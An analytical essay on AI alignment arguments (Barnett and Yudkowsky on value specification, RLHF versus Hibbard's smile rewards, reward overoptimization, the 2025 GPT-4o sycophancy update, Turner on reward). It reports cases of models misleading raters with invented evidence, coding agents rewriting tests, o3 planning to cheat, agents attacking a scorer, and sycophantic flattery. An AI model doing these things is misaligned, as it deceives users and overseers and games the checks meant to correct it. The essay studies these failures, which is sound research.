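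Developers can therefore train a model towards concepts it already has, which they could not do with Bensinger's seed. But his distinction between knowing and caring still holds. As the commenter pointed out, a model might behave as its trainers want because it cares, because it is deceiving them, or for some other reason.

### A value function that people can consult

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that MIRI should now consider alignment easier than it once did. He claimed that MIRI expected two separate difficulties and that one of them has turned out to be much smaller than it expected. Readers often took him to mean that MIRI had expected AIs not to understand human values, although he explicitly denied meaning this.

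The difficulty that shrank is what MIRI called value identification, which means specifying a function that takes any outcome and returns how good it is. The other difficulty is making an AI care about that function. Value identification requires that people can consult the function and use its answers, so an AI that understands human values is not enough, because it might lie about them or say nothing.

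Barnett thought GPT-4 came close to providing this. It usually gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and followed instructions as people meant them. He expected people would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use the answer as an adequate value function, meaning one about as good as a person's judgement. He argued that *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* set the same standard, because it describes the missing information as the judgements already in the wisher's brain.

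He had good evidence that MIRI saw specification as a problem in its own right. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Soares also distinguished specifying an objective from making a machine pursue it, and called both critical.

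*Magical Categories* also supports Barnett. Yudkowsky wrote there that novices think the task is to force an AI to obey, but that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication". He meant conveying the boundaries of categories such as "good". Yudkowsky can reply that he was talking about getting those boundaries into the AI's goals. But he presented the boundaries themselves as hard to convey, and language models have learned far more about them than they could have from labelled pictures.

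How much MIRI should change its mind depends on how much of the difficulty it had attributed to specification. Soares has said that most of the problem is pointing a powerful AI at anything at all. In Barnett's admittedly rough caricature of MIRI's position, pointing the AI is 99 per cent of the problem and choosing the right values is 1 per cent. If those were MIRI's real proportions, solving specification would change little. The 2017 talk suggests that MIRI once gave specification a larger share.

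### Thirteen thousand bits

In a May 2024 note on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky complained that people were using the essay as proof that he had expected superintelligences to find human values hard to predict. Barnett replied in the comments that he had never accused Yudkowsky of thinking this. In much of the exchange that followed, each told the other that he had missed the point.

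In a longer reply, Yudkowsky distinguished between a mind's beliefs about the world and the preferences that steer it. He supposed, for illustration, that it takes 13,333 bits to describe what people want, about as much information as a short page of plain text. He thought anything between a hundred and a billion bits would pose much the same problem. A superintelligence would have this information among its beliefs anyway, but he said the essay claims only that the bits have to get into its preferences, not that this would be hard. Perhaps people could type in 13,333 yes-or-no answers.

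Barnett thought a usable value function would make the job much smaller, because developers could make the AI care about the output of one particular program instead of having to get a complicated set of values into it. Yudkowsky objected that nobody can connect a function directly to an AI's preferences. He said the function has to exist physically, for example as a person who presses a button, and a capable AI might discover that drugging the person or seizing the button works just as well. Barnett was more optimistic about supervision. He argued that evaluating a plan is generally easier than producing one, and that people could use AI tools that have no goals of their own to help with the evaluation.

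This disagreement is about scoring, so GPT-4's sensible answers can't settle it. A language model that judges a plan usually sees only a description, which the planner may have written. The planner could write "The mother is out of the building within two seconds" and leave out the explosion, and the plan would sound like an excellent rescue. Some of the judges that Zhao and colleagues tested failed even at the much easier task of checking an answer against the correct one. But further training nearly eliminated one judge's errors, so Barnett has some reason for optimism.

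Other readers asked whether the complexity of human values matters to the argument. One suggested that if developers can't steer an AI's values, training will probably favour simple ones, so complicated human values are unlikely to appear. Another replied that any particular simple goal would be unlikely too. If a goal takes only 20 bits to specify, there are about a million goals of the same length. On these assumptions, the AI will almost certainly get the wrong values because nobody can steer it, and complexity only makes the odds worse. This is a good reason to focus less on how long a description of human values would be and more on how much control training gives developers over an AI's values.

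### How closely models' judgements match people's

Barnett's view that GPT-4's moral judgement was nearly as good as an average person's was largely an impression. Researchers have since compared models with people more carefully, mostly on how well they predict and state moral judgements.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes earlier work in which GPT-3.5's moral ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's, where 1 would be perfect. The paper disputes the wider claim that models can simulate human participants. A high correlation can also hide disagreement. If people rate four acts 2, 4, 5 and 7 on a scale from 1 (very wrong) to 9 (very good), and a model rates each act two points higher, the correlation is 1. But the act that people rated 4, or slightly wrong, gets a 6 from the model, or slightly good.

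Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, found a subtler difference. They asked five models and two groups of people, of 125 and 742, about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models ranked the doctor's moral character across these cases as people did, but portrayed whistleblowers as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. In four of the five models, competitive motives were also less strongly linked to judgements of character than they were among people.

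The result bears on predicting and, to some extent, on stating. It bears on predicting because Wu and Dreher wanted to know whether models can stand in for human participants. A model with the right ranking but the wrong motives might do well on familiar cases and badly on a new one where the motive matters more.

An average also conceals disagreement among people. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) accounts for this by putting each dilemma to a model as many times as people had judged it, then comparing the share of people who call the act acceptable with the share of runs in which the model does. If 60 out of 100 people accept an act and the model accepts it in all 100 runs, the model's answers match the majority view but don't reflect the 40 people who disagree, so the gap is 0.4.

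Models do well at stating moral reasoning that people judge to be good. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* describes another study, in which people rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning slightly above that of a representative American sample, and also above an expert ethicist's.

Models do less well on some direct comparisons with people. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) compared the choices of 25 people with the combined preferences of ten models. Each person read about the past actions of ten pairs of individuals and chose the morally better individual in each pair. In five of the pairs, one individual had done something very good and something bad, while the other had done two moderately good things. On these pairs, people's agreement with the models was not reliably different from 50 per cent. The result shows that people and models can differ over how a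 good act and a bad one add up, but it doesn't show how often they disagree in general, because the sample was small and the researchers had selected the pairs beforehand.

Making models more capable may not remove such differences. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with a nationally representative sample of American adults, using a theory that divides moral concerns into types such as care, fairness, loyalty and respect for authority. Most models gave more weight than the adults did to concerns that liberals emphasise, and less to those that conservatives emphasise. For every major developer, more capable models were further from the human average. However, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which larger models matched people more closely. The 2025 paper used only one human sample and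 calls for more before drawing strong conclusions about alignment. A model that differs from the average is not necessarily mistaken, since individual liberals and conservatives differ from it too.

*Tracing Moral Foundations* also mentions research on two kinds of inconsistency. In "moral hypocrisy", a model's judgement of a particular case conflicts with the principles it endorses. In "moral mimicry", it adapts its justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. Both are faults in stating values, but mimicry would also be a serious problem for scoring plans if it affected the verdicts as well as the justifications. An optimiser could then raise a plan's score by changing who seemed to be asking about it.

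Barnett can use these studies to judge how good the raw material for a value function is, but they don't show whether the function would stay accurate when a system searches for options that score high on it, or how the models would act when they could gain by ignoring people's values.

### Carrying out the instruction

Some of Yudkowsky's critics thought his distinction between beliefs and preferences missed their best evidence. One pointed out in the comments that even early models trained to follow instructions, such as OpenAI's InstructGPT, did what people asked as far as they could by producing text. Barnett restated his argument a year later with this as his main point. Many people on LessWrong around 2015 had imagined that a general AI would pursue a literal goal to a disastrous extreme, whereas language models usually do what their users mean.

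This is evidence about whether models act on what people mean, because carrying out an instruction takes more than understanding it. Yudkowsky replied only briefly, saying he thought it was a mistake to conclude from such systems that alignment was easy, but that explaining why would take another post.

Models don't always act on what they know people mean. A model may write a rhyming poem after a user has asked for one that doesn't rhyme, even if it knows the difference. o3's plan to cheat was more serious. Barnett didn't expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically at tasks like filling the cauldron, and in everyday use he has mostly been right, though coding agents that rewrite the tests they are supposed to pass fail in the same way on a smaller scale.

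Barnett also suggested that Yudkowsky might always have expected the trouble to start far above GPT-4's level. Current systems couldn't then provide evidence against the theory, so Barnett asked him to say at what level the trouble would start. As a test case, he proposed an AI that matches the top 1 per cent of people on long computer tasks, does what its users mean and lets them shut it down. The request was reasonable, because a theory can't be refuted if the failures it predicts are always beyond existing systems.

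Carlsmith thinks an AI with alien motives could still follow instructions safely. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he argues that the most important motives are those that lead it to reject opportunities to go rogue. An AI that runs a park, for example, wouldn't have to love old trees, as long as it refused to fell one without permission. But it would have to recognise that killing a tree by cutting a ring of bark from it counts as felling it.

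## Does learning from human feedback revive the smiles proposal?

Language models learned to do what people mean partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers showed people pairs of answers, asked which was better, and trained the models to produce more answers like the ones people chose. This resembles Hibbard's plan to reward machines for making people happy. RLHF's success could mean that Yudkowsky ridiculed an idea that AI companies later put to good use. But if his objection was right, the models should also have learned to win approval in ways people would reject if they understood them.

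### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that the method could train neural networks to play video games and control simulated robots. One of the researchers was Shane Legg, who had commented on *Magical Categories* in 2008. The training runs in a loop:

1. The AI tries something, and a person compares two samples of its behaviour. Christiano and colleagues used video clips of one or two seconds, and their contractors took three to five seconds over the average pair.
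2. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to give each sample a score that fits the person's choices.
3. Reinforcement learning changes the AI so that its behaviour gets higher scores.
4. The person compares samples of the new behaviour, and engineers update the reward model.

If samples A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

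If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 50 per cent. The chance rises to 73 per cent if A scores 1 point more than B, and to 95 per cent if it scores 3 points more. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match people's choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people choose at random a tenth of the time, which lowers the 73 per cent to 71.

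The method is useful when people can recognise good behaviour but can't define it. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a formula to reward backflips, but the robot trained with it flipped much less elegantly.

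OpenAI later applied the method to a language model that summarised text. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes how the company hired a few contractors instead of crowd workers to compare the summaries, because it wanted better data.

Developers of language models usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Training then maximises

reward model's score − β × drift,

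where β sets the strength of the penalty. To measure drift, engineers calculate how many times more probable the trained model makes each of its answers than the starting model did, take the logarithm, and average the results. If every answer is ten times as probable as before, the drift is about 2.3.

### How close is this to Hibbard's plan?

In both of Hibbard's proposals, one learned system judges how people respond and another learns behaviour from those judgements. RLHF has the same main structure, but its details differ in ways that matter for Yudkowsky's objection.

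| | Hibbard, 2001 | Hibbard, 2004 | RLHF for language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What earns reward | Signs of happiness in faces, voices and body language | Human happiness, as the machine has learned to recognise it | Answers that people are likely to prefer |
| Whose responses count | Everyone's | Everyone's, with long-term happiness weighted heavily | Those of paid raters and sometimes users, usually straight after reading |
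| Can the measure change? | No, engineers hard-wire it | Yes, it keeps learning from people's agreement | Yes, if developers collect new comparisons |
| What happens after training | The machine goes on seeking the reward | The machine goes on seeking the reward | The model usually stops learning, and no reward arrives while people use it |

RLHF is closer to the 2004 plan because people can keep correcting the reward model. Hibbard wanted his recogniser to keep up with a changing world. The reward model also needs updating, on a small scale, because an AI that improves starts to produce behaviour that wasn't in the reward model's training data.

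The biggest difference is in the last row. Hibbard's machine would pursue human happiness for as long as it ran. A chatbot normally answers using the habits it learned in training, and pleasing a user doesn't immediately change them. But developers can use the user's rating to train the next version, so over several releases the company and its models together may behave more like Hibbard's machine.

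In the 2006 emails that Hibbard published, Yudkowsky wrote that he was criticising "the technical problem with using reinforcement learning to do pretty much anything". That was too sweeping, since reinforcement learning from people's judgements has helped to produce some of the most useful AI systems. His narrower warning, that a machine might learn to produce the sign of approval without what it was supposed to indicate, has held up better.

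### Programs that learned from faces

A few teams have used facial expressions as the reward, which is closer to Hibbard's original idea than asking people to compare answers. In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) suggested, much as Hibbard had, that an AI motivated by the satisfaction people express would be less likely to act against human interests.

The researchers started with a program that drew simple sketches. A website showed the sketches to 28 people and recorded their faces through their webcams. The researchers trained a network to predict which sketches would make people smile more and frown less, and then trained a generator to produce those. In a blind comparison, people preferred the new sketches 2,843 times and the original program's 1,770 times. This is a good result from about 65 examples of each kind of drawing.

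People's facial expressions were also misleading. People smiled at the idea of a computer drawing and at the sight of themselves on the webcam, and one person beamed at a scribble. Their expressions became sadder as they saw more sketches, so the same face could mean different things at different times. The program, which was rewarded for smiles, appeared to learn that people smile more at cats with larger, smiling faces, and it had begun to draw such cats. People liked these cats, so this was an improvement rather than specification gaming.

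Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019), in *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, recorded five people's smiles as they drove around a simulated maze for about 11 minutes each. They trained a network to predict a driver's smile from the view ahead and added its predictions to a self-driving program that imitated a human driver. The car drove for an average of 52.9 seconds before it hit something without the predicted smiles and 79.8 seconds with them, and they also led it to explore about 46 per cent more ground per trip. A different reward, based on the body's stress responses, kept the car going for longer but led it to explore less.

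In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had seventeen participants watch a simulated taxi without asking them to teach it. The taxi gained 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. Participants' pay depended on its score, so they had a reason to care how it did. A network learned to infer from their faces which events were good and which were bad. In live sessions with ten new people, the taxi did better than one that acted at random for nine of them.

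Six of the researchers tried the same task by watching the recordings, and only one did reliably better than chance. Cui and colleagues noted that a smile can indicate satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. They also warned that people who knew the machine was watching might fake their reactions to control it.

These experiments support Hibbard's claim that a machine can learn something useful from people's expressions. They provide little evidence about his larger claim that such a machine would be safe, because the programs could only draw, steer or choose where to drive, and none could have changed anyone's face directly. Yudkowsky expected a weak machine rewarded for smiles to behave well, as these programs did.

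### Approval for the wrong behaviour

In OpenAI's early work on human feedback, a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. It could learn this without understanding deception, because someone approved of a clip in which the hand happened to be between the camera and the ball, and training made that position more common.

The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture so that people could judge depth. This small example fits Yudkowsky's "perfect smile detector" better than the cats do, because the raters themselves were mistaken. Even a reward model that had learned exactly what they approved of could have trained the hand to do the wrong thing.

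Language models can exploit similar mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues compared a model before and after RLHF. They gave it programming problems and questions about long passages, whose answers they could check automatically, then asked people with relevant expertise to judge the answers within a time limit.

RLHF made the model more convincing but not more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, people accepted the wrong answers more often after it, by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems. The trained model was better at defending wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and it wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried.

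Nobody had trained the model to mislead people. But if a rater has ten minutes and can't find the fault in an answer, the answer gets the same reward as one without a fault. Raters with more time or better tools would probably catch more errors, but they would make training more expensive.

### How far can training push a reward model?

Even if people never make mistakes, a reward model learns from a limited number of their choices. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when training optimises a language model too strongly against such a reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised language models against the smaller ones.

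The true score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score went on rising. When the researchers simply generated *n* answers and kept the one with the highest score, the true score followed the curve

true score = d × (a − b × d),

where d is the square root of the drift, a reflects the early benefit of optimisation, and b reflects how quickly the reward model becomes misleading. They worked out the curve from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results with up to 60,000.

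Suppose a is 1, b is 0.3, and the smaller reward model's score equals d. The drift for this method is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which gives the following invented results.

| Answers to choose from | Reward model's score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | −0.26 |

The true score peaks when d is a/(2b), or about 1.67 here, which corresponds to choosing from 43 answers. With a million answers to choose from, the chosen one is on average worse than one picked at random. A developer who saw only the middle column would think the answers were still improving.

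Gao and colleagues suggested that if longer answers are usually better in the training examples, a reward model may learn that length is always good. The error does no harm until the language model starts writing answers far longer than any in the examples. This is the problem of misplaced boundaries from *Magical Categories*.

The problem also appears in newer methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a closely related curve fits these methods when GPT-4 judges the quality of the answers. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in quality, and may have made it worse.

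Some of Gao and colleagues' results are more encouraging. Reward models held up better under optimisation when they were larger or trained on more comparisons. Larger language models did not exploit the reward model any faster, although the study tried only two sizes. In Pan and colleagues' traffic experiments, by contrast, larger networks sometimes found a flaw that smaller ones missed. But Gao and colleagues warned that their curve might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, and their experiment left out mistakes by human raters.

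### The flattering GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger, and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

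A thumbs-up is probably the closest commercial equivalent of Hibbard's smile, since it records that a user was pleased. But OpenAI named several changes that may have contributed, so the case doesn't show what the ratings alone would have done.

OpenAI's checks before the release are just as relevant to Yudkowsky's argument. The usual tests looked good, and users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly wrong, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. Asking users whether they liked the model was unlikely to reveal the problem, because sycophancy can make users like a model more.

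Myra Cheng and colleagues examined the problem more directly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, released in 2025 and published in *Science* in 2026. In the 2025 version, they found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

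This is a serious problem for any method that treats approval as a sign of benefit. Hibbard's emphasis on long-term happiness would have helped in principle, because a damaged friendship would eventually count against the advice. A rating given right after the conversation comes too early to reflect that damage.

A small bias among raters can also become a large one in the model. Itai Shapira and colleagues analysed how this happens in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). If a starting model's agreeable answers tend to score higher than its other answers, training the model to raise its scores makes it agree more often.

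Suppose a model flatters the user in 10 per cent of its answers, and raters prefer a flattering answer to a non-flattering one 55 per cent of the time. Under the preference formula, that is a score difference of about 0.2. With a drift penalty of strength β, the best possible training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.2/β).

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Odds multiplied by | Flattering answers after training |
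|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 86% |

The raters are almost evenly divided in every row, but with a weak penalty the model flatters nearly everyone.

Yudkowsky's story about smiles doesn't really cover this kind of failure. His machine did harm only once it was powerful, but a sycophantic chatbot can leave people worse off just by pleasing them. The failure appeared earlier than he expected and was much milder, and people noticed it soon enough to reverse it.

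### Does the drift penalty help?

The drift penalty partly addresses Yudkowsky's worry about bizarre solutions. If the starting model would give a certain answer once in a million times, making it the usual answer incurs a penalty of about 13.8β points. Training would favour that answer only if the reward model overrated it by a large amount. This makes the textual equivalent of a molecular smiley-face much less likely.

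But the penalty does little to prevent bad behaviour that the starting model already shows fairly often. People often flatter one another, so a model trained on human writing has learned to do it. The penalty also depends on how improbable an output is, regardless of how harmful it is. As Gao and colleagues point out, a small, well-targeted change can greatly alter a model's behaviour without much drift.

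"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found in its experiments that penalizing a model for drifting from its starting point worked like stopping the training early. The true score depended on how far the model had drifted, whether or not the training included a penalty. The paper cautions that this result might depend on its settings. If the result holds more widely, the penalty is useful only when developers have some idea of where the true score will peak.

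*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves, in a simplified model, that the possible improvement grows roughly with the square root of either the drift or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Developers should therefore let the drift grow only as fast as that logarithm. Less drift wastes some of the information in the comparisons, and more drift risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

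Because logarithms grow very slowly, going from a thousand to a million comparisons raises the theoretical limit on improvement by only about 38 per cent, even if all the comparisons are relevant to the question. Aouad and colleagues found that their rule fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons very well, although they too used a large reward model in place of people.

### Fresh comparisons

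Another reply is to keep asking people for feedback as the AI learns. Christiano and colleagues tested the alternative by training a reward model only on comparisons from the beginning of training. In the table-tennis game *Pong*, the AI sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it kept the same rally going endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the goal. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback throughout training.

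DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* presents this as a safety feature, because a person can notice unwanted behaviour and correct it. It is also a good reply to the claim that no set of examples covers every case, because people don't have to imagine every strange object in advance if the AI's own attempts show which ones it is likely to produce.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of collecting fresh comparisons during reinforcement learning, where their curve for the true score was d × (a − b × log d) and d is the distance training covers. If a is 1, b is 0.5 and training covers a distance of 4 all at once, the true score rises by 1.2. If the developers collect fresh comparisons halfway and build a new reward model, each half adds 1.3, for a total of 2.6. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same after the update, which nobody had checked. Aouad and colleagues' limit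 doesn't settle the matter either, since it covers only comparisons chosen without any knowledge of how good the answers are.

New comparisons don't help when the raters are wrong. Showing people more clips of the robot hand from the same angle would have taught it to hide the object even more reliably. New comparisons also help only if people catch mistakes while they can still correct them. OpenAI could withdraw a flattering chatbot in a few days, but Yudkowsky was worried about a machine that nobody could correct after its first visible mistake.

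His objection to Hibbard's 2004 plan, that a machine could manufacture agreement, also partly holds. Today's chatbots can persuade the people who rate them, though they can't build tiny loudspeakers that say "Good job!" Wen and colleagues' experiment suggests that training can make chatbots better at persuading raters.

### Writing the values down

Developers can also tell a model in words what they want. In 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a language model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of written principles. An AI then compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and its choices train the reward model. Anthropic used this to make its model less harmful, but still relied on people's comparisons to make it helpful.

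In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models. It explains the reasons for many of its principles and tells Claude, among other things, not to flatter people or encourage engagement for its own sake.

Principles like these address the objection in *Magical Categories* that the training examples may not reveal some values. A thousand comparisons may never include a case that separates kindness from flattery, but a person can state the difference in a sentence and explain why it matters. When Yudkowsky ruled out human-written definitions, he was considering machines that would have to learn "kindness" from the definition alone, whereas a language model has already been trained on a vast amount of text about kindness.

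A person or a model still has to apply the principles. If an AI judge decides which answers are honest, training will favour the answers it labels honest, including any it labels wrongly. The judges that accepted empty responses as correct had a much simpler task than deciding what is kind.

A principle also has no effect unless developers use it in training or testing. OpenAI's written guide for its models warned against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before the GPT-4o update, but the company had not built a test to check whether the update complied.

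### Does a rewarded system want the reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner questioned a different step of the smiles argument, the common assumption that an AI trained with a reward will come to want that reward. Turner argued that a reward only strengthens the processes that led to it, shaping the system much as a chisel shapes wood. In his view, the trained system need not care about the reward or even have a concept of it.

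In one of his examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens habits such as grabbing a can when one comes into view. If the robot later learns how the button works, it could press the button itself, but its decisions come from habits concerned with rubbish, and pressing the button puts no rubbish in the bin. It would have a reason to press the button only if training had already strengthened an interest in doing so, which could happen if the robot had pressed it during training and been rewarded.

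Turner's argument weakens Yudkowsky's prediction about wired faces. Rewarding a machine when people smile doesn't guarantee that it will want as many smiles as possible. It might instead acquire a habit of telling jokes or helping with chores, and have no reason to operate on anyone. The argument helps RLHF more than it helps Hibbard's proposal, because his machine would keep learning from the reward after people started using it, so any trick it later found for producing smiles could still become a habit.

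Langosco and colleagues' experiment supports Turner, because their agent ran straight past the coin that had earned its reward. The coding models that searched for leaked answers in Gui's tests may be another example, since this looks more like a habit from training than a successful plan to get a high score.

By contrast, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were very interested in how a test scored them. This doesn't refute Turner, who denied only that using reward automatically produces such an interest. But it means developers can't rely on his argument to rule it out, especially for models that understand how their training works.

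His argument also doesn't imply that a system will learn the goal its trainers intended. The coin agent did not, and a chatbot whose agreeable answers earned approval may only acquire a habit of agreeing. It could then mislead people even if getting a thumbs-up is not its goal.
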